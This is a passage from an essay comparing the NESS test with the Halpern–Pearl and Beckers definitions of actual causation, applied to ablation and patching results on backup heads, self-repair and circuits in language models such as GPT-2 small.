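The +1 arguably contributed, since it pushed the score in the right direction. But the 2001 definition reaches this verdict by removing the main supporter and the opponent together, and the same method gives much worse results elsewhere. Halpern describes the case, discovered by Hopkins and Pearl, that prompted the 2005 change. One person loads a gun for a second person, who doesn't shoot. A third person loads and fires another gun, and a prisoner dies. Under the 2001 definition, loading the first gun was a cause of the death, because we may imagine that the second person shot and the third did not. In that situation, the prisoner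 dies only if the first gun is loaded.

The 2005 definition avoids this result by testing parts of the contingency. If we imagine only that the third person did not shoot, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so condition (b) fails. Loading the first gun is not a NESS cause either. The third person's shot was sufficient for the death by itself, and without that shot the loaded gun would not have led to the death, because its owner never fired.

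Hitchcock thinks the 2001 definition can handle this case if the model has one more variable, such as whether the first gun goes off. Its actual value is "no", and condition (b) lets us reset it to that value even while we imagine the second person pulling the trigger. The prisoner then lives, so the contingency fails.

A running total could play the same role in a network, but this repair depends on the order of addition. If the network adds the +1 and the −8 first, the running total is −7 before it adds the +10. Resetting the total to −7 under the 2001 contingency removes the output, so the +1 is no longer a cause. If the network adds the +1 and the +10 first, the running total is 11. Resetting it to 11 keeps the output, so the +1 is still a cause, although the final score is 3 with either order.

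### Components that can be turned down

The 2005 definition becomes looser than the NESS test if components can take intermediate values. In the earlier example, the weights are 5, 5, 5 and 1 and the threshold is 10, so the margin is 6. If each component could have contributed any amount between zero and its weight, we can choose a contingency that lowers the total by exactly 6, with one five reduced to 0 and another to 4. The score is then 10 with the 1 and 9 without it. Making only part of this change leaves a higher score, so condition (b) holds and the 1 is a 2005 cause.

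The same method works for any component that supports the output, however weakly, provided that setting all such components to zero would remove the output. For example, the +1 in the previous example becomes a cause under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition if we can lower the +10 to +8.

The 1 is still not a NESS cause, because a NESS set cannot include a 5 reduced to 4. The 1 would be a NESS cause if the set could include Wright's "at least" descriptions, which make his test as permissive as Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition in this example.

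Without those descriptions, the NESS test still agrees with the 2015 definition in a single layer, whatever values we permit. The duality argument still holds if we define a flipping set as a set for which *some* permitted values would remove the output. In this example, turning down two fives can remove the output, but turning down one five and the 1 cannot, so the 1 is not part of a joint cause.

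The definitions disagree in the same way about the case in which a sergeant and a major both order a soldier to advance. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the sergeant's order is a cause, because the soldier's advance would have depended on it if the major had stayed silent. Under the 2015 definition, it is not a cause, because the major did speak and outranks the sergeant. Beckers reports that most philosophers agree that the sergeant's order is not a cause.

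Dyrkolbotn (2017) defends the looser verdict in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*. In the paper's example, Jane gives Bob half of a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full lethal dose, and he dies. Either could have given any whole percentage of a dose. Jane is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, but not under the 2015 definition or the NESS test. Dyrkolbotn thinks she should count because she contributed to the death. Anyone who excludes her must also say whether she is a cause if she gives 1 per cent or 99 per cent of a lethal dose, and any line between them would be arbitrary.

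Dyrkolbotn also finds it strange that Jane becomes a cause under the stricter tests if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose. Jane's half dose would then have been enough to guarantee the death whatever Julie did, so the status of Jane's act depends on options that Julie never took.

This objection also applies to the 2005 definition. If Julie could have given only a full dose or nothing, Jane's half dose would make no difference either way, so Jane would not be a cause under any of these definitions. Dyrkolbotn's examples are a good reason to care about small contributions, but they do not show that the 2005 definition measures them independently of what others could have done.

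Halpern and Pearl also considered a stricter version of the 2005 definition, which they called strong causation. It adds a further condition:

- **(c)** With the candidate at its actual value, the effect occurs for *every* permitted setting of W.

In a single layer, this condition turns the 2005 definition into the NESS test. The components outside W keep their actual values, so they form a sufficient set by (c), and by (a) that set is not sufficient without the candidate. The 1 beside the three fives also fails this test. Halpern and Pearl thought strong causation was too demanding, but Beckers finds little basis for this.

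### Components that affect one another

Neither the NESS test nor the 2005 definition is always the looser one when some components affect others. Beckers shows this in one direction with four on/off variables:

E = (C and D) or A

A = not D

C is on and D is off, so A is on, and therefore E is on. In a network, C and D might be components that support an output only when both are active, while A is a backup that switches on when D is off.

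C is not a NESS cause, because A is sufficient for E by itself and, with D off, no set that contains C but not A is sufficient. But C is a cause under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition. If we switch D on as the contingency, A switches off and E depends on C. Condition (b) also holds, because while C is on, E stays on whether or not we switch D on, and whether or not we reset A to its actual value.

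C is also part of a cause under the 2015 definition. Switching C off and D on together removes E, but neither change does so alone, so the joint cause is that C was on and D was off.

Beckers's example is very close to the loaded gun. C was ready to act, but its partner never did, and something else produced the effect. The 2005 definition excludes the loaded gun because silencing the other gunman is a separate part of the contingency that we can test by itself. In Beckers's example, switching D on automatically silences A, so there is no separate part to test. The NESS verdict seems to me a better account of what produced the output, because C played no part in the route that produced it.

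Halpern gives an example of the opposite disagreement. A politician wins an election if voter A votes for her or if two scanners both register a vote for her from voter B. A has access to the scanners and would set both to zero if A were not voting for her. In the actual election, A and B both vote for her, both scanners read 1, and she wins.

Each scanner's reading is a NESS cause, because the two readings together guarantee her victory however A votes, and neither does so alone. Under the 2005 definition, the two readings are a joint cause, but neither is a cause individually. Her victory depends on one scanner's reading only if A does not vote for her and the other scanner is fixed at 1. This contingency is enough for the 2001 definition. The 2005 definition also requires her to win when we change only A's vote and keep the reading being tested at 1. She loses in that case, because A's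 changed vote sets the other scanner to 0.

Under the 2015 definition, the scanner readings are not even part of a cause. A's vote is a but-for cause, because without it both scanners would read zero and she would lose. A group containing A's vote and a scanner reading is therefore not minimal. A group without A's vote cannot change the result, because A's vote is enough for a win.

A's vote and the pair of readings resemble two fires that meet, except that the second would not have started without the first. A transformer could have this structure if an early head supported the output directly and also fed two later heads that together gave enough support. The NESS test would be more useful here than the 2015 definition for finding which later heads helped to deliver the answer.

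| Candidate | NESS | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of nine equal votes | Cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| The +1 beside +10 and −8, on or off | No | Cause | No | No |
| Loading the gun that nobody fired | No | Cause | No | No |
| The 1 beside three fives, adjustable, threshold 10 | No | Cause | Cause | No |
| C in Beckers's example | No | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
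| One scanner reading | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause | No |

Examples like these cannot prove that one definition is correct. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* concedes that its author knows of no convincing way to argue for a "right" definition, and aims only to show that its new definition is useful.

### Halpern's conditions for agreement

The scanner case needs a special arrangement in which one variable controls two others. Halpern proves that a group of two or more variables cannot be a cause under the 2005 definition if no variable outside the group affects any of its members. He also proves that a cause under his version of the NESS test is always a single variable. This helps explain why the two approaches agree on many familiar examples, where the possible causes are independent of one another.

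He then gives conditions under which a cause under his NESS test must also be a 2005 cause. Suppose that X passes his test because of a set S. We need another context and a group T of variables outside S that meet four requirements:

1. In the other context, the remaining members of S do not produce the effect without X.
2. No other variable affects the variables in T.
3. X and T determine whether the effect occurs, and do so in the same way in both contexts.
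4. In the actual context, once we fix X, no change outside S can alter the other members of S.

For the nine-component vote, the other context could be an input on which five of the other eight components vote, while the candidate and the remaining three do not. If T contains those three, all four requirements hold. The scanners fail the fourth requirement because changing A's vote changes the other reading.

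Conversely, a cause under the 2005 definition passes Halpern's version of the NESS test if similar conditions hold, provided that we check sufficiency only in the actual context and one other. Roughly, that other context must produce the altered values of the candidate and of W, perhaps after we fix part of W. The variables in W must not respond to changes along the path from the candidate to the effect, and the effect must not depend on the context in any other way.

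This proviso gives the researcher a lot of freedom. Suppose we apply Halpern's version to the 1 beside the three fives, using the actual context and one in which the fives contribute 5, 4 and 0 and the 1 contributes nothing. Fixing the 1 at its actual value guarantees the output in both contexts, with scores of 16 and 10. Without that, the score in the second context is 9, which is too low to produce the output. The 1 is therefore a cause under Halpern's version, as it is under the 2005 definition. In this example, choosing the contexts has the same effect as choosing the contingency.

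Halpern's version also changes the verdict on Beckers's example. C would be a cause, because it guarantees E in every context. If D is on, C and D produce E, and if D is off, A switches on and produces E. Under Beckers's version, C is not a cause, because A can be off even when D is off. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the other variables must keep following their equations when we test sufficiency.

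### Which definitions express the idea of a sufficient set?

In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers examines whether the Halpern–Pearl definitions can be versions of the NESS idea. He argues that condition (b) in the 2001 and 2005 definitions does not obviously express sufficiency, because the variables in W need not take their actual values. He then combines six kinds of sufficiency with two kinds of necessity to get twelve possible definitions, one of which is equivalent to the 2015 definition.

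The 2015 definition uses a very weak kind of sufficiency. A set is sufficient if the effect occurs in the actual context when we fix the set's variables at their actual values and let all other variables follow their equations. Every set meets this condition, because fixing variables at the values they already have changes nothing. The definition therefore depends entirely on what happens when we change the candidate cause, which is why it can agree with the NESS test in a single layer but differ from it when components affect one another.

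Beckers also shows that every part of a 2015 cause is a 2005 cause, that every part of a 2005 cause is a 2001 cause by itself, and that every direct NESS cause is a 2001 cause. The 2001 definition is therefore the most permissive of the four. A direct NESS cause need not be a cause under the 2005 or 2015 definitions, as the scanner example shows.

Beckers prefers another of his twelve definitions. It requires a set of actual values to guarantee both the effect and the actual values along a path leading to it, whatever values the variables off that path take. The candidate must also have another possible value that would not guarantee the effect along that path or any part of it. If the candidate influences the effect only directly, this definition gives the same result as the direct NESS test, so C in Beckers's earlier example is still not a cause and each scanner reading still is.

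The verdicts can differ when a cause works through other variables. An engineer flips a railway switch, which sends a train along the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. If we follow a chain of NESS causes, the flip caused the train to take the right-hand track, and being on that track caused it to arrive, so the flip caused the arrival. Under Beckers's preferred definition it did not, because leaving the switch alone would have guaranteed the arrival along the same causal path, from switch to track to arrival. The flip is also not a cause under the 2005 definition. A network component could resemble the switch if its value only determined which of two equally good states a later component took.

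## Backup components and self-repair

In the nine-component vote, all nine components contribute at once, and the output has more support than it needs. Language models also have another kind of redundancy, in which one component produces most of the effect and later components contribute more if it is missing. This is closer to preemption than to a vote. Ablation gives much the same result in both cases, since removing one component changes little and removing several together changes a lot. Wright's test should still give different results for the two, because a backup that did nothing did not cause the output, just as a fire that arrives after a house has burned down did not cause its destruction.

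### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and John then gives a drink to someone. The right ending is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The paper identifies 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as mainly responsible. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, others steer attention away from "John", and three *name-mover heads* copy the remaining name to the output.

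*Interpretability in the Wild* removed a head by replacing its activation with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. When it removed the name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, other heads started copying the name. The paper calls these *backup name-mover heads*. It also found two *negative name-mover heads*, which make the model less likely to output the right name. It speculates that they may help the model hedge, which limits the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

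Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this circuit again. In the normal run, the right name led the wrong one by 2.57 logits on average. Removing all three name movers reduced the lead only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again, but froze the backup heads at their outputs from the normal run. This lowered the lead by a further 0.57 logits, to about 1.72 (the match with the earlier 0.57 is a coincidence). Without the backup heads' response, removing the name movers would therefore have reduced the lead by about 0.85 logits instead of 0.28.

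The backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any disruption of similar size. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random groups of three heads for those whose removal did similar damage at a similar depth. They then scored how well the growth in each head's ablation effect identified the known backups, with 0.5 being chance. The score was 0.94 after removing the name movers and averaged 0.40 after removing the matched groups.

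### Repair in larger models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its outputs on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer directly added to the logit of the model's preferred token. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

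Wang and colleagues suspected that models learn backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinchilla's developers did not use it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as how much of a head's lost direct contribution the rest of the network compensates for. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

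Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head whose output aligns with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling may account for 30 per cent of self-repair. It seems to matter less in the name-copying circuit, because when Gong and colleagues prevented rescaling there, the backup heads' effects still grew about 80 per cent as much.

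Self-repair can also occur because a later component was counteracting the one removed. Suppose one component adds 10 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 7 in response. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 3, even though nothing has taken over the first component's work. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure* and found that a small number of neurons often account for a large share of it on any one token.

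Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups switch on at all. A single ablation cannot show whether a component switches on when another fails or always responds in proportion to it. They therefore changed the main components' values in steps, from those on one prompt to those on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. In four models that judged whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 later units the researchers tested responded roughly in proportion. Of these, 52 moved in the opposite direction to the main components, and so compensated for their loss.

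Ahmad and colleagues then did the same with two of GPT-2 small's name movers. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit responded in proportion, all in the compensating direction. A negative name mover had by far the strongest response, about seven times as steep as that of the strongest backup head. Much of the apparent backup in this circuit may therefore come from weaker opposition from that head. The evidence for strict proportionality is weaker, because the extra tests fell within the range already fitted and other smooth curves would also fit their results.

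### The poisoned tea

In Wright's own example of preemption, Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Like the noon fire, the shot fails the but-for test even though it killed her.

The difficulty is that the poison appears to pass Wright's test. Paula poisoned the tea and Victoria drank it. Together these facts seem sufficient for death, but drinking the tea would not be sufficient without the poison. Wright replies that a condition is missing, because poison kills only someone who is still alive when it takes effect. Victoria was already dead by then, so the set of conditions was never complete.

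Halpern agrees that this condition matters, but he doesn't see why the set is insufficient without it. Either Victoria is already dead when the poison is due to take effect or the poison kills her, so drinking the poisoned tea guarantees that she ends up dead.

His solution, as with the late fire, is to add a variable for whether the poisoning ran to completion. The poisoning did not, and once the set includes that fact, it no longer guarantees death.

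The same variable works in Beckers's version of the test. Let S be 1 if Sharon shoots, T be 1 if Victoria drinks the poisoned tea, K be 1 if the poison kills her, and D be 1 if she dies:

K = T and not S

D = S or K

The shot guarantees death whatever the value of K, so it is a direct NESS cause. The poison could cause death only through K, and K is 0, so the poison is not a cause. If we left K out, the second equation would have to be D = S or T, and the shot and the poison would both be causes, like two fires that meet.

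A network researcher can read the backup's activation, whereas someone in a legal case has to find out whether the poison had time to work. But it is easy to forget to check the activation when running ablation experiments. Suppose a researcher records only whether each of two heads is intact or ablated, and finds that the answer appears as long as either is intact. The equation then has the same form as D = S or T. Both heads are intact in the normal run, so both count as causes, even if the backup contributed nothing.

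The main head and its backup form a minimal flipping set, because the answer disappears only when the researcher ablates both. Within a single layer, this would make both heads NESS causes, but that doesn't follow when one head controls what the other does.

### A main head and its silent backup

The trainee assassin and his supervisor came up earlier in the version where the trainee loses his nerve. In Beckers's main version, the trainee shoots and the supervisor holds her fire. To apply this to a network, let M be 1 if the main head writes the answer, B be 1 if the backup writes it, and O be 1 if the answer appears:

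O = M or B

B = not M

In a normal run, the main head is active (M = 1), so the backup is silent (B = 0) and the model gives the answer (O = 1). M = 1 guarantees the answer whatever the value of B. Without that condition, nothing guarantees the answer, because M and B could both be 0. The main head's activity is therefore a direct NESS cause. The backup's silence is not, because it does not help guarantee the answer. If a researcher ablates the main head, M becomes 0 and B becomes 1, and the backup's activity is the cause in that run.

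McGrath and colleagues asked whether responsibility for an output lies with the attention layer that produces it in the normal run or with whatever compensates when that layer is ablated, and suggested that theories of actual causation might help. Under Wright's test, in a clear case of preemption, the main component is a cause in the intact run and the backup is a cause in the ablated run.

This reasoning relies on a combination that the network never produces by itself, in which M and B are both 0. Gong and colleagues came close to producing it when they removed the name movers and froze the backups. Suppose the effect is that the right name leads by at least 2 logits. Treat the three name movers as one component and the eight backups as another, let everything else respond as usual, and take the averages as if they came from a single run:

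| Run | Lead of the right name | At least 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.57 | Yes |
| Without the name movers | 2.29 | Yes |
| Without the name movers, backups frozen | About 1.72 | No |

The name movers fail the but-for test because the lead stays above 2 when they are removed. They pass Wright's NESS test because their activity and the backups' actual outputs together guarantee a lead of 2, while the backups' actual outputs alone do not.

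The threshold of 2 is only for illustration. "Mary" beats "John" whenever its lead is above zero, and the average lead in the frozen run is still above zero. The published experiments therefore don't show that the name movers are a cause of "Mary" winning, even after accounting for these eight backups.

### When the backup already contributes

Real backups are also more active than the supervisor when nothing has failed. Those in GPT-2 small added 0.57 logits in the normal run, and Rushing and Nanda report that they sometimes copy names on ordinary text without ablation. The same components can therefore both contribute to a vote and act as backups.

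Suppose a main head adds 3 to a score and its backup adds 1, which rises to 3 if the main head is missing. Suppose also that either contribution could fall to zero. The verdicts then depend on the score that the output needs:

| Score needed | But-for causes | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Both heads |
| 2 or 3 | None | The main head |
| 4 | Both heads | Both heads |

If the output requires a score of 1, each head's actual contribution is sufficient by itself, as with two fires that meet. If it requires 2 or 3, the main head is sufficient by itself, and the backup head's contribution of 1 is neither sufficient nor necessary. If it requires 4, the output depends on both heads.

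Ablation doesn't distinguish the first row from the second. In both rows, ablating either head alone leaves the output intact, and ablating both removes it. The rows differ in what the backup contributed in the normal run. A researcher who measures the backup only after ablating the main head would find a contribution of 3, and might wrongly conclude that the backup had been sufficient in the normal run too.

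These verdicts are the same whether a backup switches on suddenly or responds in proportion. Suppose B = 1 − M, where B is the backup's output and M is the main head's output, which can take any value from 0 to 1. B rises steadily as M falls, but it is still zero when M is 1. The NESS test depends on what the components' actual values guaranteed, whereas Ahmad and colleagues' finding is about how components respond to a change.

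Anti-erasure is more awkward for the test. Suppose the output needs a score of at least 4, and the rest of the network adds 4 to the contributions of the component that adds 10 and the neuron that responds by subtracting 7. The normal score is 7. Ablating the first component also silences the neuron, so the score falls to 4 and the network still produces the output. Yet the first component is a NESS cause, because with it the score is at least 7 whatever the neuron does, but without it the score could be as low as −3 if the neuron kept subtracting 7.

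This verdict is harder to accept than the one about the trainee. The rest of the network had provided enough support by itself, and the component was needed only to overcome opposition that the component itself had caused.

### Chains of causes

Wright's test also counts an earlier component as a cause if a chain of direct causes leads from it to the effect. Mueller shows that following such chains can be useful in a small model called Pythia-70M. Samuel Marks, Mueller and others had found a feature in this model that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. Their method kept only components that affected the model's output, so it was unclear what produced this feature. Mueller then looked for components that affected the feature itself and found a chain leading from features that detect particular numbers, through features that detect sequences of numbers,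 to features that detect increasing sequences.

But-for dependence isn't always transitive. Mueller retells a story by the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and lives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have lived without ducking, but would have lived without the boulder. Mueller expects transitivity to fail often in networks, because many components usually influence each later one.

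NESS causation carries over even in cases like this one. Beckers proves it with two equations that fit the hiker's story. Let C be 1 if the boulder rolls, D be 1 if the hiker ducks, and E be 1 if the hiker lives:

E = D or not C

D = C

The variables for the boulder, the ducking and the hiker's survival all have the actual value 1. The boulder is a direct cause of the ducking, and the ducking is a direct cause of survival, because ducking guarantees survival with or without a boulder. By the chain rule, the boulder is therefore a cause of the hiker's survival.

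No intervention on D makes the boulder necessary for the hiker's survival. The boulder makes no difference if the hiker ducks and is fatal if the hiker doesn't. In a network, an early head might add misleading information that triggers a later head to correct for it. The chain rule would then count the early head's activity as a cause of the right answer.

The rule gives another strange result when a researcher ablates the main head. Setting M to 0 is a direct cause of the backup becoming active, and the backup is a direct cause of the answer. The rule therefore counts the ablation as a cause of the answer, even though the ablation failed to prevent it. Beckers calls a similar verdict "unacceptable", namely that a person's not throwing a rock at a bottle is a cause of the bottle breaking when someone else then breaks it.

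### The counterfactual NESS definition

Beckers's remedy adds a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. He and Joost Vennekens had earlier proposed a definition that accepts a NESS cause only if it has some alternative value that would not have been a NESS cause of the effect. This rules out the boulder, because its absence would also have been a cause of survival. Unfortunately, it also rules out the trainee's shot. If he had not fired, his failure to fire would have caused the supervisor to shoot, and through that shot would have caused the death.

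The counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, therefore compares the paths that the causes take. C = c is a CNESS cause of E = e if two conditions hold:

1. A chain of direct NESS causes leads from C = c to E = e along some path of intermediate variables.
2. C has another possible value that would not have been a NESS cause of E = e along that path or any part of it.

A direct cause has an empty path, because there are no intermediate variables, and the empty path counts as part of every other path. This gives the following verdicts:

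| Candidate | Its path to the effect | Path if it had been otherwise | CNESS cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main head active | Direct | Through the backup | Yes |
| Main head ablated | Through the backup | Direct | No |
| Boulder rolls | Through ducking | Direct | No |

The active main head passes because, without it, the answer would have come through the backup, which is not part of the direct path. The head affected how the answer came about, but not whether it appeared. The other two candidates fail because the alternative would have produced the effect directly.

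The definition fits name-mover heads well, because they contribute directly to the logits. It is less stable for a head that works only through a relay. Let R be a relay that is on when M is on:

R = M

B = not M

O = R or B

An active main head is still a CNESS cause of the answer, through R. An ablated main head is now also one, through B, because neither path is part of the other. If the backup responds to the relay instead, so that B = not R, the ablation is no longer a cause, because its path runs through R and then B, so it contains the active head's path through R.

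CNESS removes some of the unwanted credit that comes from chains, but whether a head that suppresses its own backup counts as a cause under CNESS can also depend on how the researcher describes the later parts of the network. Suppose a researcher treats the relay and the backup as a single later layer, which can produce the answer in either of two states. Both paths then run through the same variable, so even the active main head is no longer a CNESS cause.

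Requiring causes to be direct also doesn't help with anti-erasure. The component that adds 10 is a direct cause, while its absence would have affected the output only by silencing the neuron that subtracts 7. The component therefore meets the requirement, and anyone who thinks it deserves no credit needs a further condition.

### What ablating the main head can reveal

Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a component would be if it had a large direct contribution but the network compensated perfectly for its removal. The component could be irrelevant, or it could be important and have a good backup. Ablation measures how well the network can do without the component. That is the right measure for someone who plans to delete it, but it doesn't show what the component did in the normal run.

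Ablating the main head while freezing the later components at their normal values comes closer to showing whether the head contributed to the output. If the output persists after an ordinary ablation of the head but disappears when the later components are also frozen, their response to the ablation was masking the head's contribution.

The later components' contributions in the normal run can help show whether they are backups or opponents, which this result alone doesn't establish. A backup contributes little or supports the output slightly in the normal run and supports it more after the ablation, whereas an opponent pushes against the output and does so less after the ablation. The distinction matters because a backup can replace the main head, while an opponent only reduces how much the main head adds.

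Freezing also has a drawback. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can put a network into states that no input would produce, where it may behave erratically. Freezing makes this problem worse because it holds the later components at values suited to a signal that the ablation has removed. The NESS test concerns this kind of combination, but the network was never trained to handle it.

Finding a silent backup may require ablating the main head. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly silent backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same derivative and the same individual ablation effect in the normal run, so no score based only on these measurements can distinguish them. This seriously limits the use of such scores for predicting what a model will do after losing a head. Wright's test, however, should treat the two components alike, because neither helped to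 produce the output.

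## What experiments on trained models show about sufficient sets

Researchers can test groups of components in a trained network, but the standard experiments cover very few combinations. Nine components, each either intact or noised, can form 2^9 = 512 combinations. Noising them one at a time covers ten of these, the normal run and the nine runs with one component noised. Denoising them one at a time covers ten more, the run with all nine noised and the nine runs with one component restored. If a token needs votes from six of the nine components to win, it wins in all of the first ten combinations and loses in all of the second ten. Neither experiment tests combinations with five or six intact components, where the result changes.

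Larger experiments either remove a group of components or keep the group and replace all the others. A single run of the first kind can prove that a group is a flipping set, but a single run of the second kind can't prove that a group is sufficient. For that, the output must stay the same under *every* permitted setting of the other components, and an experiment usually tries only one.

| Result of the experiment | What it shows |
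|---|---|
| Removing one component changes the output | The component is a but-for cause, given that baseline |
| Restoring one component in a spoiled run brings the output back | The component is enough alone while the others stay at that baseline |
| Removing a group changes the output | The group is a flipping set |
| Keeping a group and replacing the rest preserves the output | The group is enough at that one baseline |

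If the components are in different layers, later ones also respond to the change, so these results match the formal terms only roughly.

### What patching one or two sites can detect

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much about a score remains unknown after patching components one at a time. They treated the score as an unknown polynomial in the components' outputs, with terms up to the third degree. For two components, a and b, the possible terms are 1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab² and b³, so the score has ten unknown coefficients. Patching only a, however many values are tried, gives four coefficients' worth of information, because a cubic in one variable has four coefficients. Patching only b gives another four, but the two experiments share the normal run, so the total is seven. The other three coefficients'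 worth, or 30 per cent, remains unknown.

With five components there are 56 terms, and single patches determine 16 of them, leaving 71.4 per cent unknown. The same formula gives 87 per cent for nine components. These figures assume that each component's output depends linearly on the earlier ones. Kadu and colleagues prove that single patches miss less when the connection runs through certain nonlinear operations, such as the one that sets attention weights.

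In 185 runs on trained models (GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters), single patches gave some information about every cubic interaction between two sites, but the evidence was weak. In 171 of those runs, patching both sites together made the interaction that their connection would tend to hide over ten times more visible, in mean-square terms.

A direct test for two components, A and B, takes four runs. Let Y be the normal score, and let Y_A, Y_B and Y_AB be the scores after replacing A, B or both. Then

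contrast = Y_AB − Y_A − Y_B + Y

is zero if replacing B has the same effect whether or not A has been replaced.

| How the output depends on the components | Y | Y_A | Y_B | Y_AB | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each adds 1 to a score | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B are two of nine voters, and the token needs six | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

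The last row shows that a researcher who records only whether the token wins would learn nothing about the nine-component vote, even by testing every pair.

Kadu and colleagues applied this test to GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, using the correct name's lead in logits as the score. Each pair consisted of a name-mover head and an earlier head that steers its attention. Changing the earlier head altered the name mover's effect by a median of only 2.62 per cent of its typical size, though the largest change in a typical run was 17.4 per cent. A repeat on 24 new prompts also found small changes, but a comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive. The results suggest that the two heads' direct contributions to the logits are nearly additive. The researchers set the name mover's output themselves in these runs, so the test doesn't cover the earlier head's influence on that output.

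### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines noising and denoising to classify the connections in a circuit. It distinguishes three kinds of gate, according to how a component depends on the earlier components that feed it. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. A connection is an AND input if only noising detects it, an OR input if only denoising does, and an ADDER input if both do.

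To check this classification in GPT-2 small, the researchers removed one or two inputs of the same gate and measured the damage to the model's predictions on the name-copying task. Removing two inputs of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one input of an OR gate did very little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two inputs did much more damage than removing one.

ADDER gates contributed by far the most to the output, and OR gates the least. The inputs of an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, while those of an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. The observed redundancy was therefore mostly local, with a few interchangeable heads feeding the same later component.

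It is harder to say how common each kind of gate is. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds of connection, but two other search methods found far fewer OR connections. The classification also assumes that the noising and denoising circuits contain equal numbers of connections. If one circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections are misclassified.

None of the three gates in this scheme represents a six-of-nine vote by itself. Chen and colleagues state that any circuit can be represented as a combination of these gates, and a six-of-nine vote can be written as an OR of 84 ANDs, one for each minimal sufficient set. But noising and denoising one voter at a time would not recover that structure.

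A greedy search finds some of the nine voters, because it leaves each apparently harmless change in place before trying the next. Suppose it goes through the nine voters in order:

1. When noising, it removes voters 1, 2 and 3 without losing the token. Removing any further voter would lose it, so the search keeps voters 4 to 9.
2. When denoising, it restores voters 1 to 5 without recovering the token. Restoring any one of the others would now recover it, so the search keeps voters 6 to 9.
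3. Comparing the two lists makes voters 4 and 5 AND inputs and voters 6 to 9 ADDER inputs, while voters 1 to 3 are missing altogether.

The six voters from the first step are a minimal sufficient set, and the four from the second are a minimal flipping set. However, the labels in the third step are arbitrary, because all nine voters do the same thing and a different order would give them different labels.

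### Groups whose removal changes the answer

Yavuz tested every subset of a small group of neurons, which avoided arbitrary search orders. The experiments used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but reaching it requires knowing that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons, half by their measured individual effects and half by estimated ones, then used patching to replace their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is.

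Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B.

A single neuron was enough to change the answer in eight of the 28 cases. In the other 20, no single neuron among the 12 changed the answer but a group of them did, which is the pattern that the but-for test misses.

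The neurons' effects also resembled weighted votes. Typically, the sum of the single-neuron effects, reduced by about a fifth, accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the variation among subsets, depending on the model. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed clearly from simple addition. If the neurons did not influence one another, every neuron in a minimal flipping subset would be a NESS cause of the model's preference for "Scar" over "Simba", with the patched values as the alternatives.

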